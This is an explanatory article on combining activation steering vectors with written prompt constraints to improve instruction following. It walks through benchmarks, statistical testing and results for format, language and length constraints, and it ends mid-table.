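# Combining Activation Steering with Written Instructions for Instruction Following

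## What is being combined: written constraints and steering vectors

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People usually control the output by putting instructions in the prompt. Activation steering instead adds a vector to the numbers the model computes while generating text, leaving the prompt and the trained weights unchanged. A developer can use both methods in the same run, for example by asking for JSON in the prompt and adding a vector that pushes the output toward JSON. Since 2024, several research groups have measured the effects of this combination.

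The word "instruction" can mean anything from a whole request to a rule about commas. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for a constraint, which is a self-contained rule about some aspect of the output that a user can attach to many different requests. The request without the constraint is the base query. For example, "List some facts about Lionel Messi" is a base query, and "ensuring the output is valid JSON" is a constraint on it.

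Four kinds of constraint come up often. A format constraint might be "Provide the answer in JSON format", a length constraint "Answer using at most three sentences", and a language constraint "Please respond using only the Punjabi language". A word constraint might require the answer to mention "AI" at least three times, or never to mention it. Separating the constraint from the base query also separates following the instruction from knowing the answer, so a response in valid JSON meets its format constraint even if it gets Messi's birthday wrong.

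### Where the vector goes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For every token, the model keeps a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. The open model that Meta describes in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) has 52 layers and a list of 6,656 numbers for each token. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token. If someone adds numbers to the list at a middle layer, the change therefore carries through all the remaining layers and can affect which word comes out.

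A steering vector is a list of the same length, pointing in a direction that shifts the output toward some property. The general edit is

h' = h + c·u

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, u is the direction, and c is the steering strength. If u has length one, the effect is easy to state: the component of h along u goes up by exactly c, and the components at right angles to u stay where they were. With c = 0 the model runs as usual, and a negative c pushes away from the property. To get u for a constraint, Stolfo and colleagues subtract the model's average activations on plain base queries from those on the same queries with the constraint attached. They then make the edit at a single layer, at every token position.

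No single value of c works everywhere. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, points out that raising the strength of a conventional steering vector does not reliably increase adherence and can reduce fluency and coherence. Text is oversteered when raising the strength has made it repetitive, incoherent or wrong about the task, even if it still meets the constraint.

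The words of a written constraint are tokens in the prompt, and the model's attention layers carry information from them into the residual stream at later tokens. (A separate family of methods strengthens that attention directly.) The prompt and the steering vector therefore both change the residual stream. If they push it in the same direction, the vector may be redundant, or it may supply a push that the words did not. They may also interfere with each other.

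Steering might add something to a written instruction by countering instruction drift, the tendency of a model to depart from an instruction as its text grows longer. The written instruction stays at the top of the context while text accumulates below it, but steering at every token adds the vector again each time. Stolfo and colleagues give drift as their reason for steering at all positions. They suggest only that steering *potentially* counters it, and they are right to be cautious, because drift is hard to detect from a pass rate. Suppose a model told not to use commas slips on average once in a thousand tokens, regardless of position. It would pass about 90% of the time on answers of 100 tokens and only about 61% on answers of 500, without any drift. To demonstrate drift, an experimenter has to show that slips become more frequent later in the text.

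### How a program checks a constraint

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that tests objective constraints, such as whether an answer contains a comma, and leaves out matters of opinion, such as whether it has "a funny tone". IFEval has 541 prompts covering 25 kinds of constraint, each checked by a short deterministic program. The researchers appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt and used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as a demand for five paragraphs in under twenty words. The model then varied the phrasing, and the researchers edited every prompt by hand.

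IFEval yields four accuracies, and papers do not all report the same one. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the responses meet, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose constraints are all met. If a prompt asks for a title, four bullet points and no commas, a response that meets the first two constraints but contains a comma scores two thirds at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level. A model that met each constraint 90% of the time, independently, would fully satisfy a prompt with three constraints only 73% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it scored 83.6% at the instruction level and 76.9% at the prompt level.

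Those two figures use strict checking, in which the program examines the response exactly as written. This can fail a response over trivial formatting. If the user wants the email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the added asterisks make the string match fail. Loose checking therefore tests the original response along with every version made by removing the asterisks, the first line (to skip "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these, for eight versions in total. The response passes if any version passes. This also allows false passes, because an answer that is too long can meet a word limit once its first line is removed.

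Stolfo and colleagues use the loose criterion for format constraints, which is reasonable for studying whether a vector represents a format. It is too lenient for someone feeding the output to a JSON parser, because the loose check discards a conversational first line that would make the parser fail.

By 2025, models had become good at the particular 25 constraints in IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which attaches 58 new constraints to 300 unpublished user prompts. The new constraints involve counting, copying and sentence-level planning. One, for example, requires two declarative sentences for every question. Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models of the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. Part of the gap between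 the benchmarks exists because the new constraints are harder, but Pyatkin and colleagues attribute much of it to overfitting, and the pattern of scores is consistent with that.

### How often models still miss

For the small open models on which researchers usually try steering, the gap was still there in late 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of fully open models, gives both benchmarks side by side, with prompt-level strict accuracy and with the models' step-by-step "thinking" switched off:

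| Model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 87.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.3 | 34.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 82.8 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 25.7 |

So a good model of this size fails about one IFEval prompt in seven and roughly two IFBench prompts in three.

Larger models do much better. They have little left to gain on IFEval, where the best score on the LLM Stats leaderboard by June 2026 was 0.950, from Qwen3.5-27B. On IFBench, even the top-scoring models miss about one constraint in six. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares seven open models under common settings and finds scores between 57.7% and 82.9%, this time counting the share of constraints met per prompt. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page in November 2026 was 83.3%, from Grok 4.3.

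These scores are hard to compare across reports. *Apertus 1.5* reports an IFBench score of 34.3 for Qwen3.5-9B, while *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), another NVIDIA report, gives 58.9 for the smaller Qwen3.5 4B. Differences in thinking mode and choice of metric probably explain most of the gap. A steering result is therefore meaningful only when compared with an unsteered run of the same model under the same settings.

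A deeper weakness of both benchmarks is that their checkers test whether a response meets the constraint but not whether it does the task. Gibberish without commas passes the comma rule. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) takes this weakness as the starting point for its own benchmark. Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen the problem when they trained a Tülu model with the checkers as its reward. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model rates general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Steering could cause the same trade-off, and a pass rate alone would not reveal it.

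Goldstein and colleagues score responses on content as well as on following the constraints. They find that the strongest models score near the maximum when each rule applies to one section of a document, but no model scores above 0.85 when the rules cover the whole response, as they do in IFEval and IFBench. GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

### Four conditions and two kinds of change

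With two ways of delivering a constraint, each either present or absent, an experimenter has four conditions to run:

| | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| **Constraint not in the prompt** | neither | vector-only |
| **Constraint in the prompt** | prompt-only | combined |

The "neither" condition measures how often a model satisfies a constraint without the written instruction or the vector. Stolfo and colleagues found that models satisfy around 10% of format constraints they haven't been told about, for instance because a rephrased sentence happened not to need a comma. Vector-only results must exceed this baseline to show that the vector conveys the constraint at all. Testing whether the vector helps a model that has already read the rule requires comparing the combined condition with prompt-only.

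An output can go from failing to passing, or the reverse, between the prompt-only and combined conditions. A *rescue* fails under prompt-only and passes under combined, and a *breakage* does the reverse. *Reinforcement* means rescues outnumber breakages. Averages show only the difference between the two counts, not how large each count is.

Suppose that 80 of 100 prompts pass with words alone and 84 pass with both. Here are two experiments that would produce those figures:

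| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both times | 78 | 70 |
| Rescues | 6 | 14 |
| Breakages | 2 | 10 |
| Fail both times | 14 | 6 |
| **Prompt-only passes** | **80** | **80** |
| **Combined passes** | **84** | **84** |

In experiment A, the vector leaves most working outputs intact. In experiment B, it fixes most of the failures but breaks an eighth of the outputs that worked, which would be unacceptable for many applications. The two averages are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 16 broken outputs.

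McNemar's test, which Stolfo and colleagues use, is built for such paired data. The prompts that pass both times or fail both times contain no information about which condition is better, so the test drops them. It then asks about the rest: if the vector had no net effect, each changed output would be equally likely to be a rescue or a breakage, like the toss of a fair coin. Writing r for rescues and b for breakages, the test statistic is

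(r − b)² / (r + b)

The numerator depends on the net gain, which is all that the averages show. The denominator is the number of changed outputs, which determines how large a gain chance alone would produce. Experiment A gives 16/8 = 2 and experiment B gives 16/24 ≈ 0.67. In an exact coin-toss calculation, chance produces a split at least as lopsided as A's 29% of the time and one at least as lopsided as B's 54% of the time. An unpaired comparison of 80% with 84% would give the same result for both experiments because it ignores the pairing.

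Neither experiment comes near the threshold of p < 0.01 that Stolfo and colleagues set, which requires a statistic of about 6.6. If the proportions held on more data, A would reach it with about 330 prompts and B with about 1,000, so on IFEval's 541 prompts the same four-point gain would be significant in A but not in B. A significant result doesn't show how many breakages there were, because a small net gain will be significant on a large enough benchmark even if there are many breakages.

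Similar gains in score can come with different shares of tasks that got worse. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) studies further training by reinforcement learning rather than steering, but it reports how many tasks got better, got worse or tied, which steering papers would also need to report. On a test of whether the model retains instructions, the score rose by 6.3 points, with 23 tasks better, 5 worse and 41 tied. On a test of complex instructions, it rose by 7.6 points, with 107 better, 61 worse and 234 tied. The share of tasks that got worse was 7% on the first test and 15% on the second.

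Some of those changes will be noise, because each task score there averages several attempts, and two batches of attempts by an unchanged model would also differ a little. Similarly, in any steering experiment that samples its outputs at random, a few rescues and breakages would appear between two identical runs. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this by decoding greedily, always taking the most probable next token, so any change in output between prompt-only and combined is due to the vector.

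## Format and language rules: adding a vector when the prompt already states the rule

Stolfo and colleagues ran their broadest test of the combination on format constraints. They tested 13 kinds, including JSON output, all-lowercase text, no commas, an exact number of bullet points, and an answer in a named language. They group language with format because it also changes an answer's form but not its content. Each model answered the same test prompts in all four conditions.

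### Building the vector

The method is difference in means, applied to pairs of prompts that differ only in the constraint. For the lowercase rule it goes as follows:

1. Take a base query and write a second version that adds the constraint, such as "Answer using lowercase letters only".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the input.
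3. Subtract the plain version's activation from the constrained version's.
4. Do this for many base queries and average the differences. Call the result v.
5. Divide v by its own length to get u, a vector of length one.

In symbols, with x for the activation on a plain prompt and x⁺ for the activation on its constrained version:

v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ),  u = v / ‖v‖

In an instruction-tuned model, the last input token is usually a marker that opens the assistant's turn. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its response. The marker is the same in both versions of the prompt, so any difference in activation must come from the text before it. Averaging this difference over many queries removes most of what is specific to any one query.

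Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose there are only two base queries:

| | Plain prompt | With the constraint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | (2, −1) | (4, 4) | (2, 5) |
| Query B | (−2, 1) | (2, 4) | (4, 3) |
| **Average** | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | **(3, 4)** |

Here v is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8).

IFEval does not mark which part of a prompt is the constraint, so the researchers had GPT-4o remove the constraints, leaving the base queries. GPT-4o then added each format constraint to every base query. After removing combinations that overlapped with the test set, the researchers had about 450 examples per constraint. They computed 12 vectors for the constraints other than language and one for each of 19 languages.

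As a check, they put each vector through the model's final step, which converts activations into token scores, and listed the highest-scoring tokens. For Phi-3, the JSON vector favored an opening brace and "json", and the lowercase vector favored "lower" and "lowest". The German vector favored German words such as "die" and "dies", but the Urdu vector favored the English words "Islam" and "Pakistan" rather than Urdu words. The tokens are related to the constraint in each case, but a vector like the Urdu one might push toward a topic as much as a language, and only a test on actual outputs can show whether it does.

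### How strongly the vector pushes

For length limits, the researchers set the steering strength by hand. For format constraints they use a formula. It starts from the average projection of the constrained prompts onto u:

z̄ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ⁺·u

When the model processes a new token with activation x', the strength is

c = z̄ − x'·u

and the edited activation is x' + c·u.

In the example above, the two constrained prompts have projections of 5.6 and 4.4, so z̄ is 5. Suppose a new prompt gives x' = (1, 2). Its projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so c = 5 − 2.2 = 2.8. The edit moves the activation to (2.68, 4.24), which has a projection of 5. Any other starting point would also end at 5, whereas an ordinary steering vector would raise every projection by the same amount.

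This matters when the prompt already states the constraint. The following effects are derived from the formula, and Stolfo and colleagues did not measure them. If the written instruction has already brought the projection to 4.9, c is 0.1 and the vector does almost nothing. If the projection is 6, c is −1, and a vector meant to enforce the constraint pushes slightly away from it. If the projection starts at 5 and falls to 3 over a long answer, c grows from 0 to 2. The method could therefore counter instruction drift if drift shows up as a falling projection.

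At the last input token, where the model starts its answer, c averages exactly zero over the prompts used to build the vector when the constraint is in the prompt, and exactly ‖v‖ when it isn't. In the toy example, the constrained prompts get strengths of −0.6 and +0.6, and the plain prompts get 4.6 and 5.4. The vector therefore makes a large change at this token under vector-only and, on average, none under combined. Under combined, it still reduces the differences between prompts by pushing up those where the written instruction registered weakly and pulling down those where it registered strongly. One would expect rescues among the weak ones, and breakages are possible among the strong ones.

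Other positions are harder to reason about, because the researchers measure z̄ at the end of the input but impose it everywhere. Halfway through a correct lowercase answer, the projection may be far from z̄ for reasons unrelated to the constraint, and then c will be large although nothing needs correcting. The target is also an average over all constrained prompts, including those where the model goes on to ignore the constraint. Stolfo and colleagues note that such prompts may weaken the vector and suggest filtering them out in future work.

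The paper describes c somewhat inconsistently. The formula computes it "at a given token position", but the discussion of limitations describes a fixed steering weight throughout generation. If c stayed fixed during an answer, it could not adjust to a falling projection, and any possible protection against drift would have to come from adding the same vector at the same strength throughout. c is probably computed per token, since the formula is explicit and the limitations discussion may be referring to the length experiments, which do use fixed weights.

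### Choosing a layer, or none

The four models are the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, all small open models from 2023 and 2024. The best layer for steering depends on the model, on the constraint and on whether the prompt states the constraint, so the researchers searched for it separately in each case. They tried a range of layers on validation prompts and measured how often the answers met the constraint.

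They also screened for degenerate text using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case the small, older GPT-2. A perplexity of 2.5 means that GPT-2 was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens at every step. Ordinary prose has a much higher perplexity, but text that keeps repeating one sentence can fall below 2.5. The researchers rejected any layer that produced even one output below this threshold. From the rest they chose the layer with the highest accuracy, or the earliest one in a tie. If no layer beat the unsteered model, they did not steer for that constraint at test time.

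The reported "steering" accuracy therefore measures a policy of steering only where it helped in validation. That is a sensible way to deploy a vector, but the figure doesn't show how often the vector would have done harm if applied everywhere.

The search used only eight validation prompts per constraint, so a layer could be chosen for passing a single extra prompt. With many layers to try, some were probably chosen by chance. Validation answers also stopped at 384 tokens, while test answers could run to 2,048, so the perplexity screen would miss any repetition that began after token 384. An answer cut off at that point also can't close its JSON brackets or reach a required last sentence, so a vector might have scored well in validation partly by making answers shorter.

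### What the vector added

The test set has 163 format prompts. Without the written constraint, steering raised accuracy from about 10% to about 30%, a significant gain in all four models. With the written constraint and no vector, accuracy was between 60% and 90%, depending on the model. The vector clearly carries information about the constraint, but a sentence in the prompt works far better. *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that later studies also found that steering often does worse than writing the instruction.

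Letter case is an exception. Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B followed the lowercase and all-capitals rules more often with the vector alone than with the written rule alone. Adding the same vector at every token may suit these rules well because they apply to every word and don't change from one prompt to the next.

The gain from adding the vector to the written constraint was smaller. The published paper reports a noticeable improvement in two of the four models, but only Phi-3's is significant at p < 0.01. In an earlier version, Stolfo and colleagues called both improvements significant. The results are good evidence that the vector reinforces written format constraints in one small model, and weaker evidence that it does in another.

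The vector may still help the other models, because 163 prompts are too few to detect a true gain of three or four percentage points at this threshold. The researchers use the exact form of McNemar's test. If the vector causes no new failures, it must fix eight existing ones to pass the test, a gain of 4.9 points, since the chance of eight coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. If it causes five new failures, it must fix 19, a net gain of 8.6 points. A model that already passes 90% of the prompts fails only about 16, so the vector would have to fix half of those without causing any new failures.

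The paper reports averages and statistical significance, but doesn't count the prompts where the model followed the rule only with the vector, or only without it. Stolfo and colleagues released their code in March 2025, so another group could get those counts by rerunning the prompts.

### Which constraints still gained from a vector

For every model, constraint and setting, the researchers list which layer they steered, if any. The table below shows how many of the four models did better on the validation prompts with steering at some layer than without steering.

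| Constraint | Without the written constraint | With the written constraint |
|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 4 | 4 |
| All lowercase | 4 | 3 |
| Some words in capitals | 4 | 3 |
| No commas | 4 | 3 |
| Number of bullet points | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted text | 4 | 3 |
| Whole answer in quotation marks | 3 | 3 |
| JSON | 1 | 3 |
| Several labeled sections | 0 | 3 |
| Set ending phrase | 0 | 3 |
| Title in double angle brackets | 1 | 0 |
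| One of three fixed answers | 0 | 0 |
| **Total (out of 48)** | **29** | **31** |

The validation sets are so small that a single entry means little. In total, though, a vector helped about as often when the prompt stated the constraint as when it didn't, which is surprising because the written constraint leaves much less room for improvement. The researchers steered Phi-3, the only model with a significant gain in the combined setting, for ten of the 12 constraints in that setting, and the other models for between six and eight.

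JSON, labeled sections and the ending phrase did better with the written constraint than without it. The ending phrase is the clearest example of why this could happen. Its constraint requires the answer to finish with a particular sentence, such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?", and the sentence differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose the activation difference for each prompt has a shared part of size 2, which represents finishing on a given sentence, and a part of size 3, which represents the particular sentence and has its own direction. Averaging over 100 prompts with 100 different sentences leaves the shared part at 2 but shrinks the part for each sentence to 0.03. The resulting vector might push the model toward ending on some set phrase, but it contains almost no information about which one, and the checker accepts only the exact phrase.

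Stolfo and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why the vector alone fails. It also suggests why the vector might work in combination with a written instruction, although they do not draw that conclusion. When the prompt contains the required sentence, it supplies the wording that was lost in averaging, and a general push to end with a given sentence could be enough to make the model use it. The same explanation fits labeled sections, because the prompt specifies how many sections to write and what to call them.

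A plot of Phi-3's differences for individual prompts supports this. The differences cluster tightly for the lowercase, JSON and no-comma constraints, so each constraint's average resembles its individual differences, but they are scattered for the ending phrase. Tight clustering does not guarantee that a vector will help, since the differences for the title constraint also cluster well but its vector almost never helped.

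The title constraint requires a title in double angle brackets, and the "fixed answers" constraint requires exactly "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe". Across both constraints, all four models and both settings, the search found a useful layer in one of 16 cases. With the constraint in the prompt, the models already complied almost perfectly, which left little to improve. The vectors also sometimes pushed the model too strongly toward the characters the constraint requires, so it wrote a string of opening angle brackets instead of a title.

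Even when a vector can help, applying it at the wrong layer can make the model worse at following the written instruction. When the prompt already included an instruction to use JSON, steering Gemma 2 2B toward JSON at its later layers broke more correct responses than it fixed, and it also lowered text quality. The researchers avoided this by steering at layer 13.

### Languages

Languages show the opposite pattern from the ending phrase. Across 76 combinations of 19 languages and four models, Stolfo and colleagues found a useful layer for adding the vector in 46 when the prompt did not name the language and in 21 when it did. They explain that the models typically answered in the requested language once the prompt named it. The difference is clearest for German, Italian and Russian, where all four models gained from the vector without the written request and none gained from it with the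 request.

Their measurements of the activations help explain why the vector had so little left to add. In Phi-3, two unrelated queries that both ask for an answer in Urdu produce more similar activations at the last input token than the same query with and without the request for Urdu, so the written request affects the activation more than the subject of the question does. The request for quotation marks also has a clear effect, but it does not outweigh the subject, and adding the quotation-mark vector still improved three of the four models when the request was in the prompt.

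The vector still helped with some languages named in the prompt. Arabic and Hindi gained in three of the four models, and Marathi and Swahili in two. Small models of that generation had probably seen less text in these languages than in German or Italian, and may have been more likely to switch back to English. That is a guess, and with so few validation prompts, chance could explain some of the selections. Without the written request, no vector worked for Gujarati or Punjabi in any model, perhaps because steering toward a language does little for a model that can barely write it.

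Each language has its own vector, which avoids the averaging problem seen with the ending phrase, but the developer has to know which language the user wants before choosing a vector. The developer of an application that serves only German speakers knows this in advance. A general chatbot would need to detect the language from the prompt, and by then the model has usually interpreted the request correctly anyway.

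### Effects on the quality of the answers

To test whether steering makes responses worse, the researchers had GPT-4o write up to five yes/no questions about each base query. For an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency, one question was whether the essay explains the political and economic climate of the time. GPT-4o then answered the questions for each response without seeing the constraint. The quality score is the share of "yes" answers.

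When the prompt stated the constraint, adding the vector lowered the score slightly in every model except Gemma 2 2B. Steering without the written constraint lowered the score somewhat more, by about as much as writing the constraint into the prompt without steering. The larger drop fits the scaling formula, which gives larger values of c when the prompt does not mention the constraint.

Stolfo and colleagues conclude that steering lowers quality about as much as a written constraint does, but GPT-4o scores the answers without being given the constraint, so it can mark an answer down for obeying it. Another of the sample questions about the Van Buren essay is whether the text is in "clear, grammatically correct English", and an answer in German would fail that question even if the user had asked for German. Some of the measured drop, both from steering and from the written constraint, therefore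 comes from answers losing points for following the constraint. This affects the comparison between combined and prompt-only less, since most answers in both conditions obey the constraint. That comparison also shows the smallest drops, which is encouraging for combined use.

An average can still hide bad individual answers. One of the ten Phi-3 outputs with the largest drops in score is a story about a film villain that the vector steered into capital letters. By the fourteenth item of its list, the model was alternating between the same two sentences about the villain's redemption, and the score fell from 1 to 0.4. Although the answer fully met its constraint, it is a clear case of oversteering that the perplexity screen did not prevent. The repetition may have started too late for the shortened validation runs to catch.

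In another case, Phi-3 explained how the 13 colonies differed from Britain's other colonies in North America. With steering, it listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the 13 instead of Georgia and the two Carolinas, and noted beside each that it was not originally a British colony. The score fell from 0.8 to 0. Such an error is worse for a user than repetition because it is harder to notice, and neither the constraint checker nor the perplexity screen can detect it.

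Both examples seem to come from vector-only runs, because the queries appear without any constraint and the unsteered story is in ordinary mixed case. They provide less evidence about the combined condition, where the formula should usually produce weaker steering. The researchers say such failures are few but give no count.

Stolfo and colleagues trace some of the oversteering to the IFEval checkers. The checker for labeled sections, for example, only tests whether the headings exist, so the layer search can favor a setting that produces headings with no text under them. Oversteering affected Phi-3 and Mistral more than the Gemma models, which they tentatively attribute to Gemma's longer training. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* addresses oversteering by comparing the model's steered predictions with its original ones at each step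 of generation and adjusting the steering strength accordingly.

### Vectors from tuned models in base models

All the results so far concern instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to answer requests. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, often ignores a written constraint, so adding a vector can help more.

Stolfo and colleagues tried steering the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with vectors from the base model itself and with vectors from the instruction-tuned version of the same size, which they expected to represent the constraint more clearly. A vector from one version can be used in the other because the two have the same architecture, and earlier research had found that instruction tuning changes the weights very little.

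In the published results, the borrowed vectors raised accuracy in both base models, with and without the written constraint. In Gemma 2 2B, they beat the model's own vectors in both settings. A LessWrong post, *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, applies activation vectors to assistant behavior in general. The base version of Qwen3-4B with these vectors came close to the tuned version on a simplified conversation test, although the author warns that the scores don't entirely match the impression from using the models.

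The advantage of borrowed vectors is less certain when the prompt states the constraint. In the earlier version of the Stolfo paper, Gemma 2 2B passed 40.5% of 163 such prompts with the tuned model's vectors and 36.2% with the base model's own, or 66 passes against 59. Even if the tuned model's vectors passed the same 59 prompts plus seven more, the exact test would give p ≈ 0.016, which misses the paper's own threshold of 0.01. For Gemma 2 9B, the same version reports no significant improvement from steering once the constraint was in the prompt, and suggests that vector quality may not have been the limiting factor.

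Even with the written constraint and the better of the two vectors, base Gemma 2 2B met about 40% of the constraints, while the instruction-tuned models met between 60% and 90% with the written constraint alone.

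## Length limits and required or forbidden words

The lowercase rule is the same in every prompt, so one vector can work for all of them. In length limits and keyword rules, the number or word changes from one request to the next. Stolfo and colleagues use one vector for brevity and state the number in the prompt, but they compute a separate vector for each keyword.

### One direction for brevity

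A length limit can be any number of sentences, words or lines, so computing a vector for every possible limit would be impractical. Averaging over prompts with many different limits would mostly cancel out the specific numbers, as it did with the required ending phrases, and leave a general push toward short answers. To get that push directly, the researchers add phrases such as "Be concise" to 50 base queries and compute the difference in means at layer 12 of Phi-3.

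Their example is Phi-3's response to "Write a movie plot that involves dream, fist fighting, and superpower", with no written limit:

| Steering strength c | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The word count falls each time the steering strength increases, but unevenly. Doubling the strength from 5 to 10 removes 25 words, and doubling it again removes 122. The average sentence stays between 20 and 27 words long, so the model shortens the plot by writing fewer sentences. Even at strength 40, the response is a coherent one-sentence plot with a dream, a fight and a superpower.

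This is one hand-picked prompt, but Phi-3's answers to 50 base queries also tended to get shorter as the steering strength increased. A second vector, built from phrases such as "Provide a long answer", made the answers to the same queries longer. The brevity vector from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B also shortened the base model's output.

### Adding the vector to a written limit

For the combined test, Stolfo and colleagues took 200 other base queries and added a written limit of at most n sentences, with n from 1 to 5. They ran Phi-3 on these prompts with and without the brevity vector, at a fixed strength of 20. The vector improved compliance at all five limits. They call the gains significant, which under their test implies that compliance rose by at least four percentage points at every limit.

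This is stronger evidence of reinforcement than the format results, but it comes only from Phi-3, which was also the only model with a significant combined gain on format.

A maximum length is also an easy constraint for this vector to help with. Steering toward shorter answers can bring an answer under the limit but will rarely push one over it, so it should fix many violations and cause few. The verbosity vector might similarly help with a minimum length, but the researchers tested that vector only without a written limit.

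The experiment compares the brevity vector only with the written length limit on its own. A comparison with a longer prompt would also have been useful. The vector comes from phrases such as "Be concise", so the obvious alternative is to add "Be concise" to "at most three sentences". If that worked equally well, a developer would have little reason to use the vector.

A pass also doesn't show whether the answer is shorter than it needed to be. If the user allows five sentences and the model writes two, the answer passes but may leave out things the user wanted. With a five-sentence limit, steering shifted answer lengths downward, but they still varied, and the researchers report no collapse into very short answers. They also had GPT-4o rate the quality of 100 of the outputs. Steering lowered the scores by an amount within the range of the drops that written limits alone caused. Tighter written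 limits caused larger drops, as expected when the rating questions ask what an answer covers.

### Shortening is different from counting

The brevity vector contains no target length, so its effect depends on how long the answer would have been without it. Suppose the user wants exactly four sentences, and a certain strength cuts every answer to a quarter of its length. An answer of 20 sentences becomes five, which is too long, and one of eight becomes two, which is too short. A lower strength would fix the second answer but make the first even longer. The prompt therefore has to specify the number, and the vector can only correct a general tendency to exceed it.

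Researchers have also found a direction for length with a different method, and the results were similar. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations, to predict how many tokens remain in an answer. They then used the probe's weights at one layer as a steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,319 grade-school math problems. At layer 24, the average answer was 155 tokens long at strength −8 and 283 at +8, compared with 227 without steering. The typical answer shrank to 0.65 times its original length at −8 and grew to 1.21 times at +8.

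Steering toward longer answers shortened them at layer 8, but the same steering at layer 16 made most answers run on until they reached the 1,024-token cutoff. Merzouk and colleagues did not test a random direction for comparison or check whether the steered answers were still mathematically correct. Their prompts contained no length limit, so the experiment is vector-only.

The probe's errors suggest why steering along this direction would not produce an exact length. On the math problems, its estimate of the remaining length was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 tokens for always guessing the median. An error of 37 tokens is still about a sentence or more.

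For exact lengths, Stolfo and colleagues computed a separate vector for each limit from one to five sentences, using instructions to answer in exactly that many sentences. They added each vector to prompts that stated the same limit, using the same layer and strength as before. Compliance improved significantly for four of the five limits. When the limit was four sentences, response lengths moved closer to four and peaked more sharply there.

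The four-sentence vector may not encode the number four. If Phi-3 usually writes too much, any vector that shortens answers somewhat could produce the same improvement. In the researchers' two-dimensional map of the activation differences, those from "be concise" prompts lie at one end and those from limits of three or more sentences cluster at the other, so the vectors may mainly encode rough degrees of length. Adding the four-sentence vector to a prompt that asks for two sentences would help settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

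### Later tests with a written limit

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, combined written length limits with a different way of editing activations. They looked for individual activations in the output of an early attention layer that track how many tokens the model has written, then multiplied the most predictive ones by a constant during generation. This changes each activation in proportion to its size instead of adding a fixed direction.

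The task was to shorten a sentence by deleting its less important words. Moon and colleagues used three prompts: one with no limit, one with the number of tokens to delete, and a detailed one that also gave the original length and the number of tokens to keep. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the edit changed the length most consistently with the detailed prompt, even when the edit scaled only one number. With the other two prompts, the edit could not make the summaries shorter.

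With the detailed prompt, the best single internal number also explained more of the variation in how many tokens the model had written: 38%, compared with 14% when the prompt gave only the number of deletions and 11% when it gave no limit. This fits the idea that the written limit supplies a signal the edit can amplify. But the best numbers under the detailed prompt were not the same ones as under the other two, so the researchers probably weren't making the same edit in all three cases.

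One of their examples shows the written limit and the edit in conflict. The original sentence, about an Armenian footballer, has 22 words, and the reference summary, which determined the limit in the prompt, has nine. Without the edit, the model wrote seven words:

| Multiplier | Words in the summary |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 1 (no edit) | 7 |
| −5 | 10 |
| −10 | 19 |

A multiplier of −5 happens to bring the summary closer to nine words, but −10 takes it far past the target even though the limit is still in the prompt. The method also failed on newer models with grouped-query attention (where several attention heads share part of their computation) unless the researchers first fine-tuned those models on the task.

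A vector trained for one particular limit may encode the number itself. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski et al., 2026) trains input tokens for 15 constraints, including ranges such as 50 to 70 words, numbers of sentences, languages and letter case. Each token is a learned vector that takes the place of a word at the end of the prompt, so it enters the model at the input rather than at a middle layer. Training adjusts the vector until the model's predictions match those it makes when given the constraint in words.

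The researchers tested the written constraint, the token, and both together. These are the shares of answers that met a single constraint, averaged over all 15:

| Model | Written only (%) | Token only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
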